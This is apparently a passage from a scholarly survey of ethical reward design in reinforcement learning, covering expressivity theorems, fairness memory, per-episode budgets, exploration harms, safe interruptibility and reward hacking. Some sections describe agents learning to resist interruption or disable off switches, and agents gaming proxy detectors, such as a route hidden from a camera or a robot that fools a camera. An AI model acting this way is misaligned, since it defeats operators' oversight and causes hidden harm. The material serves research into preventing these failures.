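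Skalse and Abate also argue that a reward should rank suboptimal policies correctly, because agents rarely find the best policy in complex environments. They prove that when designers rank policies on several objectives, a single Markov reward can reproduce the whole ranking only if the ranking is equivalent to one based on a weighted sum of the objectives. This excludes strict priorities, limits, and judging a policy by its worst result on any objective, except in degenerate cases.

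The shortcut example with two routes is too simple, because more task reward always means more injuries. Adding a third route, "long way", which is harmless and worth 5, shows the difficulty. One agent always takes the long way. Another takes the shortcut once in a thousand episodes and otherwise takes the detour, for an average task reward of 9.001 and 0.001 injuries per episode. If avoiding injuries has strict priority, the first agent's policy is better. A weighted sum ranks it higher only if the injury weight w is above 4,001. If the second agent took the shortcut once in a million episodes, w would have to be above 4,000,001, so no weight gives the right ranking for every probability of taking the shortcut.

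This does not contradict the ethical embedding of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which only has to rank the best policy first. It is also debatable whether the weighted sum is at fault. People accept a tiny risk of injuring someone whenever they drive to work, and few would think this wrong if the benefit is large enough. The example therefore counts against strict priority at least as much as against rewards. Equal treatment is a harder case for the defenders, because the requirement is reasonable.

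### Putting the past into the state

A reward can express equal treatment if the state records the first decision. Designers can then give 1 point when the second applicant gets the same rule as the first, and 0 otherwise. AA and BB tie for the highest ethical reward, and AB and BA tie for the lowest. With the task rewards above and an ethical weight greater than 2, the agent learns BB, the better of the two fair policies. If the task rewards changed so that A worked better, the same ethical reward with a large enough weight would produce AA.

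Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how far this remedy extends. The reward hypothesis, due to the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that every goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. They start from preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories, and assume the four axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive expected utility:

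- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if the first option is at least as good as the second, and the second as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one option lies between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it.

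Preferences that meet these axioms have a utility function u, which gives every history a number. The reward for a new step t after history h can then be the change in utility,

r = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The rewards over a whole run add up to the utility of its history, apart from a constant. Equal treatment meets all four axioms, with a utility of 1 for fair histories and 0 for unfair ones. Strict priority fails the fourth axiom. For example, a trip that injures nobody but takes the long way is worse than the detour and better than the shortcut, yet no lottery over those two is exactly as good as the trip, because any chance of an injury makes the lottery worse.

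Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom for a reward that does not depend on the past. Roughly, adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them but must not reverse it. Equal treatment breaks this axiom because rule A is the better choice for the second applicant if the first got A and the worse one if the first got B. Promises, debts and apologies work the same way. For example, whether handing over ten euros is a gift or a repayment depends on what happened before.

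Bowling and colleagues point out, however, that a reward of this kind may require a complete memory of the history, which a limited agent or observer may not have. With two rules and 20 applicants, there are over a million possible records of the agent's decisions, and a tabular agent would need separate Q-values for each. A summary of the history is usually enough. For example, if the agent must apply the same rule to every applicant, the state needs to hold only the first decision and whether the agent has departed from it since. But the designers have to know which facts about the past matter morally before they can decide what to keep.

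Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues study this choice for fairness between people or groups in *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023). Two countries might each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan gives the first country all of its doses before the second gets any, while another gives each country 10,000 a month. The totals are equal at the end, but the second plan seems fairer, so designers must decide when to measure fairness as well as what to record.

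They prove exactly when a finite memory is enough to track how well each person has fared. The measure must take finitely many values, and a machine with finitely many internal states must be able to compute it from the history. A count that can grow without limit does not qualify, though in practice a run usually ends before the count becomes too large to handle.

Their algorithm, FairQCM, is a version of Q-learning that reduces the real experience needed to learn with the larger state. After each real step, it also updates the Q-values for other histories the agent might have had. For example, when the agent applies rule A to the second applicant, the program can work out the reward whether the first decision was A or B, because the record does not affect how the environment responds. These extra experiences don't come from what the agent did, so the method relies on Q-learning being off-policy.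 Alamdari and colleagues prove that the tabular version converges under the 1992 conditions on step sizes and repeated visits.

They tested a version of FairQCM with a neural network in two simulations. In one, a baker shared out a doughnut at every step among five customers, who were not always at the counter. In the other, a bank had to lend equally to two groups while making a 10% profit. FairQCM produced fairer results than agents that used a memory without the extra updates, and than an agent with a recurrent network that had to learn for itself what to remember. Among the other agents, the best kind of memory varied between the tasks.

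Memory does not help with requirements about what is possible. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring that an agent always be able to return to its starting state. The agent need not actually return, so its history does not show whether it has complied. Many moral requirements have this form, such as not leaving a patient where nobody could reach her in an emergency. If designers know the environment, they can work out which states meet the requirement and write a reward for that environment. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment unless the requirement does not depend on the environment. A robot that moved to a different hospital would therefore need a new reward, even though its duty had not changed.

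### The average night and every night

A reward that reflects the past can also settle whether good conduct on average is enough. Let G stand for an agent's totals in one episode, such as points earned and violations committed, and let u be a utility function that turns these totals into one number. Designers can apply u in two places:

utility of the average = u(E[G])

average of the utility = E[u(G)]

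E stands for the average over episodes. The first criterion takes this average before scoring the result, so a good episode can make up for a bad one. The second is a per-episode criterion, which scores each episode on its own totals and then averages the scores.

The example of the delivery robot choosing among three roads past a hospital shows the difference. Suppose the utility of a night is the number of points the robot earns if it wakes at most five patients, and 0 otherwise.

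| Policy | Average points | Average patients woken | Utility of the average | Average of the utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle road every night | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between fast and slow | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The coin toss has the better average outcome, but it has no utility on any actual night, because the robot wakes ten patients on half the nights and earns nothing on the other half.

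If u is a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Designers who use a fixed ethical weight therefore cannot choose between them. A constrained MDP limits expected cost, which is an average, so its limit belongs with the first criterion.

Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, designers cannot get the second criterion by changing the original reward so that large totals count for less. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their totals can differ only by a constant and a positive scale. This result bears on a dispute described in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton had claimed that a single reward can represent cautious attitudes to risk as well as weighted objectives, and that a general method based on one reward is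 better than special methods for each case. The theorem limits that claim to rewards that depend on what has happened so far in the episode.

Once the state includes the episode's running totals, designers can use Bowling and colleagues' construction, rewarding each step with the change it makes to u. If the hospital robot has earned 4 points and then wakes a sixth patient, its utility falls from 4 to 0, so that step has a reward of −4. If it had earned 8 points, the reward would be −8. The agent needs to observe the totals because the penalty for waking one more patient depends on them.

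### Four methods in a survival game

Singh and colleagues used this construction in their preprint of August 2026. Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off monsters. All were trained with PPO instead of Q-learning. The researchers defined three dilemmas:

- No Killing: cows, bats and snails are easy food, and killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants to eat instead.
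- Sustainability: each unit of wood beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- Proportional Force: killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a violation.

They compared fixed penalties, some of which also ended the episode, with a weighted sum at five different weights, a Lagrangian method with four different budgets, and a per-episode objective. With v violations and a game score of R, the per-episode utility for a budget of k violations was

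u = gate × R − v

The gate is a smooth switch that is close to 1 when v is at most k and close to 0 when v exceeds k. With a budget of one and a score of 34, an episode with one killing has a utility of about 32.9, but a second killing exceeds the budget and lowers the utility to about −1.9.

Singh and colleagues did 183 training runs, with three random seeds for each setting. They then tested all the agents in the same version of the game, without penalties, and counted every violation. All four methods could reach much the same combinations of average score and average violations. Reducing violations to nearly zero lowered each method's average score by 5 or 6 points out of about 37. This is expected in theory, since some weighted sum can already reach any point on the frontier of averages. Any difference between the methods must be in how violations are spread over episodes.

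The table compares three agents with similar scores on No Killing, each tested in about 2,400 episodes. The last column gives the average number of violations in the worst tenth of episodes.

| Agent | Average score | Episodes with more than one violation | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode objective, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
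| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The large gap between the first and last rows is partly a result of the settings. With a weight of 0.1 on a 10-point penalty, the weighted-sum agent loses 1 point per killing. The per-episode agent loses the same for its first killing but nearly everything for its second. The weighted-sum agent had no comparable reason to stop at one, and it committed violations nearly twice as often per step as either of the others. Its higher score hardly makes the comparison generous to it, contrary to what Singh and colleagues say, because higher scores on a shared frontier generally go with more violations. The Lagrangian agent is a better comparison because it scored almost the same as the per-episode agent, and the difference in violations between those two is small.

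The per-episode agent could also observe its running totals. To check whether this extra input explained its results, Singh and colleagues gave the same input to agents that maximised a weighted sum. One of these averaged 1.12 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, with a score of 32.5. An ordinary weighted-sum agent with a score of 32.9 averaged 1.18. The extra input alone therefore made little difference, and neither agent matched the per-episode agent, which averaged 1.04 with a higher score. This supports the conclusion that the per-episode agent's objective was responsible for its results.

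On Sustainability the gap was wider. The per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent with the closest score. In their worst tenth of episodes, the two averaged 1.14 and 3.73 violations. But this was a weaker test, because a violation earned only about 1.1 points, barely more than the 1-point penalty within the budget, so the per-episode agent had little reason to use its allowance. One training run also collapsed. Proportional Force tested very little, because even agents with no ethical training almost never attacked from a distance. Its rule also makes no exception for threats, so shooting back at a distant archer counts as a violation.

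All the results come from one game, and with only three seeds the scores are very uncertain. The step-by-step rewards add up exactly to the episode's utility only when there is no discounting. The main experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which Singh and colleagues estimate shifted scores by up to 3 or 4 points. During training, an agent that killed two creatures in a single step was penalized for only one, though both kills counted in testing.

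The per-episode objective is also an average, so it doesn't ensure that every episode is acceptable. With the figures above, a second killing lowers utility by about 35. An act with a 1% risk of causing one therefore lowers expected utility by about 0.35, and the agent will do it to gain half a point. In this sense, the budget heavily penalizes a second killing but doesn't prohibit it.

It is also not obvious that averaging leaves anything out on No Killing. Suppose one agent kills one cow in each of ten episodes, and another kills ten cows in one episode and none in the other nine. Both kill ten cows, and the average counts all of them, but only the first agent stays within a budget of one per episode. The argument that good conduct in one episode doesn't help a victim in another is a convincing objection to offsetting harm with good deeds, but it doesn't show that concentrated harm is worse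 than the same harm spread out. Whether it is worse depends on the case. Felling many trees at once may destroy a forest that would have recovered from slower losses, and if each episode involves a different family, a bad episode may put the whole burden on one of them. Designers need a reason like these before they choose the per-episode criterion. They also have to decide what counts as an episode, since a budget of one violation per episode allows seven a week if each episode lasts a day.

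### Degrees of goodness and kinds of reasons

Some philosophers doubt that a reward can represent morality even if it produces the right behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik approach the question through metanormative theory, which studies concepts such as rightness, goodness and reasons without settling which acts are right. They point out that goodness comes in degrees, since one act can be better than another and some acts are neutral, whereas an act is either right or wrong. A reward also comes in degrees, so it cannot represent rightness. At best, it measures how good an act is or how strong a reason there is for doing it.

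A further problem for both readings is that a single reward reduces different kinds of reasons, such as promises and harms, to one number. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you can save a drowning child. You ought to save the child, but the promise still matters, which is why you owe your friend an apology. If saving the child adds 100 to the reward and breaking the promise subtracts 1, the agent receives 99, which doesn't show that a promise was involved.

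Defenders can answer the first point by distinguishing a step's reward from the policy that maximises total reward. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves allow that one can call an action right if it belongs to the optimal policy for a moral reward. With an ethical weight of 2, the shortcut is worth 8 and the detour 9, so the agent takes the detour. By this standard the shortcut is wrong, not merely less right than the detour. Utilitarians have long derived a yes-or-no judgement from degrees of goodness in the same way, by calling an act right if no available act would be better.

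This answer makes morality very demanding, as did Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' definition of an ethical policy. Giving a tenth of your income to charity would be wrong if you could have given a fifth. An agent that maximizes reward is free to choose only between options that score exactly the same. To allow more choice, designers can give every permissible act the same ethical reward, but the reward then no longer distinguishes doing enough from doing more.

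A second answer is that the reward is a means of producing the required conduct, not a theory of morality. Abel and colleagues separate the question of what a task is from the question of which signal will get an agent to do it, and treat reward as an answer to the second. Designers can think in terms of duties, permissions and reasons, and then look for reward values that produce the required conduct. On this view, it is not a problem that rewards come in degrees, even if moral requirements do not. Suitable reward values must exist, however, and the case of equal treatment shows that whether they do depends on what the state records.

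Defenders can point to methods that keep several rewards to represent different kinds of reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik think the ranked values of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues fit better than Noothigattu and colleagues' switching between policies. Each ranked value can stand for a different kind of reason, whereas the reward that Noothigattu and colleagues infer from demonstrations mixes moral penalties with points from the game. But Knoks and Slavkovik object that a fixed ranking makes one kind of reason always outweigh another. A child's welfare matters more than a promised dinner, for example, but a promise to deliver medicine may matter more than a child's wish for company.

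A weighted sum can handle this case, because the size of each reward may depend on the state even when the weights are fixed. The penalty might be 1 for breaking the promise about dinner and 50 for breaking the promise about medicine. A weighted sum can also represent the apology if the state records the broken promise and a later reward depends on making amends. The defenders still cannot avoid comparing the two kinds of reason, since the designers must put both on one scale to choose the numbers.

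Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise the same concern from within the field in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Because of the completeness axiom, a reward can express only goals for which every pair of options is comparable. Citing the philosopher Ruth Chang, they note that values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable. Incomparability differs from a tie, which adding one euro to either option would break. When a person can't say whether a more just policy is better than one that makes people happier, an extra euro usually won't settle the matter. An agent with one reward has to either rank the two policies or treat them as tied, in which case an extra euro would decide between them.

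The best reply to the objection that some values are incomparable is that an agent still has to act, as does a person who holds such values. Multi-objective methods can postpone the comparison by computing every policy that no other policy beats on all counts and letting people choose among them. This keeps the conflict visible, but someone still has to choose, and the agent that carries out the choice behaves as if it had ranked the options. Incomparability is therefore a good reason for people to make the choice themselves, but it doesn't show that a reward could not produce the conduct they choose.

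### Virtue as a stable habit

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object to both rules and rewards. They argue that rules fail in ambiguous or changing situations and do not instil lasting habits, while a single reward hides the trade-offs between values and encourages agents to game it. They draw instead on virtue ethics, which puts character before duties or results. They treat a virtue, such as honesty, as a disposition of the whole policy that persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change. One could test for this by reversing an agent's incentives or replacing its partners, then measuring how much of its good behaviour remains.

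This is a fair challenge to a weighted sum. As the shortcut example showed, an agent with a fixed ethical weight behaves well only while the reward for misbehaving is low enough, whereas an honest person should stay honest however large the reward.

The remedies that Ghasemi and Crowley propose are mostly forms of reinforcement learning, however, and at least one of them has the same weakness. It is called affinity-based reinforcement learning. Designers write down a template policy that behaves virtuously, and the agent maximises

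expected reward − λ × (mean squared difference between its action probabilities and the template's)

In a simulation inspired by the video game *Papers, Please*, agents acted honestly more often as the penalty weight λ rose. If an agent faces a single choice between honesty and a bribe worth b points, and the template is always honest, it maximises bx − λx², where x is the probability of taking the bribe. It therefore takes the bribe with probability b/(2λ), up to a maximum of 1. With λ at 5, it takes a 1-point bribe 10% of the time, a 2-point bribe 20% of the time, and a 10-point bribe every time. The penalty makes the agent more honest, but how often it acts honestly still depends on the size of the bribe.

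Methods that do not put ethics and the task on one scale do better on this test. An agent that ranks honesty first, or has a reliable filter against taking bribes, refuses a bribe of any size. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether reinforcement learning must in the end reduce all ethical guidance to a single number. It need not, because neither a ranking nor a filter does so. Ghasemi and Crowley also sketch a combined system, which they have not tested. In it, a filter first enforces the rules that allow no exceptions, and a second component then chooses between a virtuous policy and a utilitarian one according to the context.

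Virtue ethics also concerns what an agent would do in situations that never arise. A border guard who would take a bribe is not honest, even if nobody has ever offered him one. A reward alone cannot distinguish this guard from an honest one. In one example from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they have the same value from the start under every reward. Designers can change the training instead, by beginning some episodes with the offer of a bribe. The agent then encounters that state, and an ordinary penalty can distinguish a guard who refuses from one who accepts.

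## What happens to the guarantees when the agent has to learn

The theorems about ethical weights, rankings and budgets mostly describe the best policy for a correct reward. An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't start with that policy and may never reach it. It has to try harmful actions to find out that they are harmful, and its choices depend on estimates that contain errors. The reward may also be wrong or change while the agent is learning.

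### Injuries during exploration

With ε = 0.1 and two actions at Start, the agent picks the shortcut at random in 5% of episodes, even after it has learned that the detour is better. Over 5,000 episodes, that comes to at least 250 expected injuries. A larger ethical weight doesn't lower this figure, because random choices don't depend on the Q-values.

The risk of a violation grows with the length of the task because the agent may explore at every step. Suppose one of the four actions in each state is harmful. With ε at 0.1, the agent takes it at random in 2.5% of steps, so the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 92%.

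The convergence theorem requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, including any action that injures someone every time.

Designers can spread these injuries out by reducing ε over time. If ε is 1/n in the nth episode, an agent that already prefers the detour will take the shortcut at random only about 4.5 times in 5,000 episodes. It will still try both actions infinitely often, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit.

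But an agent that explores less also takes longer to discover the harmless route. Suppose w is 2, α is 0.5, every entry starts at 0, and the agent takes the shortcut in its first episode. The shortcut's entry then climbs towards 8. The agent has to try the detour six times before the detour's entry passes 8, because the goal's value first has to propagate back through Middle.

Reducing exploration reduces harm only once the agent has learned what to avoid. With ε fixed at 0.1, the agent takes about 120 episodes to try the detour six times, and it causes about 360 injuries in 5,000 episodes. With ε at 1/n, it tries the detour about four times on average in 5,000 episodes. Most such agents would still be taking the shortcut at the end, after causing nearly 5,000 injuries each.

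Designers can let the agent make its mistakes in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt, or use an action filter to exclude the shortcut from the start. But like a filter, a simulation requires some of the knowledge the agent was supposed to learn, because it has to model accurately how people get hurt.

### Which slips the agent learns from

In the cliff walk, Q-learning learns the path along the edge and SARSA learns a longer, safer one, because the two methods respond differently to random steps. Suppose the edge path runs past ten squares of cliff and the agent can move in four directions. With ε at 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff at each square, so it falls on about 22% of its crossings.

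When a Q-learning agent falls, it lowers the entry for stepping off the edge but not the entry for the move that brought it to the edge. The update for that earlier move uses the highest entry in the square it led to, which is still the entry for walking straight on.

SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next. In 2.5% of cases that action is a step over the cliff, which loses 100 points, so moving onto an edge square loses roughly 2.5 points on average. Walking one row further away adds only two steps in total, a far smaller loss than the one expected over ten edge squares.

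If the cliff were a crowd of pedestrians, a Q-learning agent would learn to drive close to them and would hit people while exploring.

Q-learning accounts for accidents caused by the environment. If the car's wheels slipped in 2.5% of moves, the slips would be part of the transition probabilities, and the agent would learn to keep its distance. Q-learning ignores only the agent's own random choices, so it suits an agent whose designers will switch off exploration before anyone uses it. If the agent will keep exploring, SARSA's values describe its behavior more accurately.

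SARSA's caution can also make it choose the harmful route. With ε at 0.1, SARSA values the detour at 8.55 instead of 9 if Middle has the "stray" action, which ends the episode with no reward.

If w is 1.1, the shortcut is worth 8.9. Q-learning then learns to take the detour, while SARSA learns to take the shortcut and injures someone. SARSA would learn to take the detour only if w were above 1.45. A weight large enough for the optimal policy may therefore be too small for an on-policy agent that never stops exploring.

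### Stopping an agent without teaching it to resist

Q-learning's updates don't depend on which action the agent takes next, which is useful when people need to interrupt the agent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Those trips earn nothing, so outdoor work brings only 0.5 on average and the robot has a reason to stay indoors. Because interruptions reduce its reward, an agent might also learn to disable its off switch.

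Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. When an operator presses the button, the agent follows a fixed interruption policy, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. They call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under the following conditions:

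- The MDP is finite, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The rewards are bounded, and the step sizes meet the conditions of the 1992 theorem.
- The agent's own policy becomes greedy in the limit, but despite the interruptions the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The probability that a press of the button takes effect rises to 1 slowly enough to leave room for that exploration.

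The last condition is awkward for an emergency button, because it means the button must sometimes fail. If operators always stopped the agent in a certain state, it could never try the other actions there. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the agent ignores the button with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. That chance is one in ten on the hundredth visit and one in a hundred on the ten-thousandth. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the probability of obeying could rise faster.

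SARSA does not have the property. In the counterexample, the discount factor is 0.5, and the agent can earn 1 point per step on a route where operators sometimes force it to take an action worth nothing, or 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and the other place is worth 1.8. Once at least half of the interruptions take effect, the route is worth at most 1.75, so SARSA learns to stay where nobody interrupts it.

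Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change to Sarsa. After an interruption, the agent updates its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it. They prove that the resulting algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, is also safely interruptible.

The proof assumes that the reward is correct, which limits how useful the property is for ethics. Suppose an operator makes the agent take the detour every time it heads for the shortcut, but the reward still omits the injury. The interruptions leave the shortcut's entry at 10, so the agent heads for the shortcut again in the next episode. It doesn't learn to resist the operator, but it doesn't learn that the shortcut is wrong either. Operators would have to correct the reward as well as interrupt the agent.

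How people interrupt the agent also affects what it learns. If they carry the robot indoors, Q-learning treats the interruption as part of the environment, and the robot will learn to avoid it.

### Errors in the estimates

An agent's Q-values contain errors throughout training, and Q-learning systematically biases them upward. Its update uses the highest estimated action value in the next state, and when several estimates are noisy, the highest is likely to be too high. If ten actions are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate is on average 0.15 above the true value.

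A standard demonstration lets the agent either end the episode for no reward or move to a state with many actions, whose rewards vary randomly around −0.1. Ending the episode is better, but at first Q-learning strongly favours moving on, because a few lucky rewards make some of those actions look worthwhile. With a constant step size, some of this bias towards moving on remains even after long training.

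The bias can easily exceed a small ethical margin. Suppose a harmless route is better than a harmful one by 0.1, but the harmful route leads to the state with ten equally good actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bias raises the harmful route's value by about 0.14, so the agent will tend to choose it. If the harmless route had more options, the bias would favour that route instead, so when the margin is narrow, the agent's choice depends on irrelevant features of the problem. In the Public Civility Game, the ethical policy is better by only 0.012 at the recommended weight.

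When an agent learns ethical values in a separate Q-table, overestimating those values means underestimating harm. Suppose each of ten actions carries a 5% risk of injuring someone, and the estimates of that risk have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 1.9%, so an agent that plans to take the safest-looking action will expect less than half the true risk. This matters for lexicographic methods and for filters that rely on learned estimates of future violations.

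Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two tables. At each step the agent picks one at random to update. It uses that table to choose the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. If chance errors make an action look too good in one table, they probably won't do the same in the other. The method needs twice the memory but no more computation per step.

With a table and shrinking step sizes, the errors eventually disappear, but they may grow with a neural network. The simplest example has one parameter, θ, and two states with one action each. The model gives the first state a value of θ and the second 2θ. The first state leads to the second, all rewards are 0, and γ is 0.9, so both true values are 0.

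When the agent updates the first state, its target is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ. This is higher than θ, so the update raises θ, which also raises the value of the second state and therefore the next target. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies θ by 1.08, and after 100 updates θ is about 2,200 times its starting value. A table would not have this problem because it stores the two values separately. The estimates would also settle if the agent updated the second state as often as the first, since each of those updates pulls θ back towards 0. An off-policy method does not guarantee this, because it can learn from experience that updates the two states in any proportion.

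Copied target networks and random samples of past steps make such failures less common but don't restore the convergence guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* states that deep Q-networks often fail to converge to an optimum. An error that keeps growing can exceed any finite ethical margin. Even when training is stable, learning about the task in one state can change the estimated cost of harm in another, because the estimates share parameters. Designers can check for this only by testing the trained agent.

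### When the detector is a proxy

Even a perfectly trained agent may behave badly if its reward is wrong. A program usually can't observe harm directly, so it uses a detector, such as a camera system that recognises collisions or a classifier that scores sentences. The ethical reward is then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers care about.

Suppose the example has another route, "tunnel", which leads straight to the goal for 10 points and injures two people outside the camera's view. With a weight of 2 per injury, the values are as follows.

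| Route | Injuries | Injuries detected | Value by the detector | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Tunnel | 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The agent first improves by giving up the shortcut for the detour. It then discovers the tunnel, which raises its reward by another point but lowers the true value by 3. A larger weight does not help, because the tunnel is worth 10 to the agent whatever the penalty for a detected injury.

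*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. An agent could then raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward by switching from one policy to the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point for each room cleaned. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much. Whether a designer can safely leave something out therefore depends on how much the omitted parts are worth together.

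Even the safer proxy fails once the robot can choose at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, and another tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. The first has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. The second has a value of 0.5 on both, so it scores higher than the first on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over all the policies that an agent could follow in an MDP, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. A small change in a policy can shift these frequencies in any possible direction, so unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same directions, some change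 will raise the policy's value under one reward but not the other.

The result still holds when restricted to policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, there are always non-constant, unhackable proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward, but a given collision detector may not be one of them.

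Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if a reversal exists anywhere, even between policies that the agent would never come across. They remark that a dishwashing reward gives no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent is very unlikely to solve it while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy can therefore lead to harm but won't necessarily do so.

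*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a designer would worry about. The definition assumes a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one.

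The tunnel also meets this definition. If the reference policy mixes the shortcut and the detour, the detector is perfectly accurate on everything the agent does, but the policy that the detector scores highest is worse than either route.

This danger has appeared in experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that placed itself between a camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so that it appeared to be grasping it. They also cite work by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed, so a designer who checked the agent only early in training would have missed the problem.

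Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. For ethical rewards, that validation needs a measure of harm other than the detector used in training. A second camera inside the tunnel would reveal the injuries that more data from the first camera would still miss.

### When the ethical reward changes

The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes a fixed reward, but the reward may have to change when people revise their ethical standards or designers correct their mistakes. The theorem also requires step sizes to shrink toward zero, so the agent is slow to learn from later corrections.

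Suppose an agent has taken the shortcut 1,000 times for a reward of 10, with a step size of 1/n on the nth try. The designers then notice the injuries and add a penalty of 2, which makes the shortcut worth 8. The shortcut's entry is the average of all its past rewards, so it drops below the detour's 9 only after more than 1,000 further injuries. With a constant step size of 0.5, two injuries would be enough. Under a constant step size, convergence is no longer guaranteed when rewards or transitions are random, but the agent can forget an outdated reward.

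Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) make this trade-off deliberately in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*. They designed two variants of Q-learning, QSOM and QDSOM, for agents that must adapt when the ethical reward changes. Both variants keep step sizes constant and do not reduce exploration over time.

The agents represent buildings in a simulated smart grid, a local electricity network in which households, offices and a school share limited energy. At each step an agent observes 11 quantities, such as the hour and the charge in its battery, and then sets 6 others, such as how much energy to consume or buy. All of these quantities are continuous, so an ordinary table could not list every possible value.

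QSOM deals with this by using self-organising maps, small neural networks that learn a set of typical examples from data. In the best settings that Chaput and colleagues found, one map holds 144 typical situations and another holds 9 typical actions, so the Q-table needs only 1,296 entries. A decision takes four steps:

1. The agent finds the typical situation closest to what it observes.
2. It picks a typical action at random, giving higher probabilities to those with higher Q-values.
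3. It adds a little random noise to that action and carries it out.
4. If the result is better than the table predicted, it moves the typical action towards the noisy version.

The agent also updates the Q-values and the map of situations. QDSOM works the same way but uses a map designed to reorganise itself after a sudden change.

In the hardest test of adaptation, the reward at first covered only over-consumption. After 2,000 steps it became the average of over-consumption and equity, which is how equally comfort was distributed among the buildings. After 6,000 steps it also included each agent's own comfort. Chaput and colleagues compared their algorithms with DDPG, which trains one neural network to choose actions and another to evaluate them, and with MADDPG, a version in which agents share information during training. The table gives average scores over ten runs, where 1 is roughly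 the best possible.

| Energy needs | Buildings | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average day | 26 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Average day | 100 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Full year | 26 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Full year | 100 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

QSOM did best in every version, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. QDSOM, whose maps should have made it more adaptable, came second.

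The scores are weaker evidence of moral adaptation than they appear. Each is an average over the whole run, including the steps before the reward first changed, so it doesn't isolate how quickly the agents adjusted. The first change may also have required little adjustment. As Chaput and colleagues point out, an agent can satisfy the over-consumption reward by consuming nothing. If every building did that, their comfort would presumably be equal, and adding equity to the reward would give them no reason to change. Only the later addition of comfort clearly conflicts with what the agents had learned.

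Permanent exploration is also more acceptable in an electricity network than on a road, because a building that occasionally requests too much energy causes a small and reversible harm. An agent at Start that never stopped exploring would keep injuring people.

### Which results apply to other algorithms

Results about rewards and optimal policies do not depend on how the agent learns. For example, a potential-based bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged whether the agent uses Q-learning or PPO. The proof that a large enough ethical weight exists in a finite MDP, the limits on what a Markov reward can express, and the theorem about hackable proxies also hold whichever learning algorithm the agent uses.

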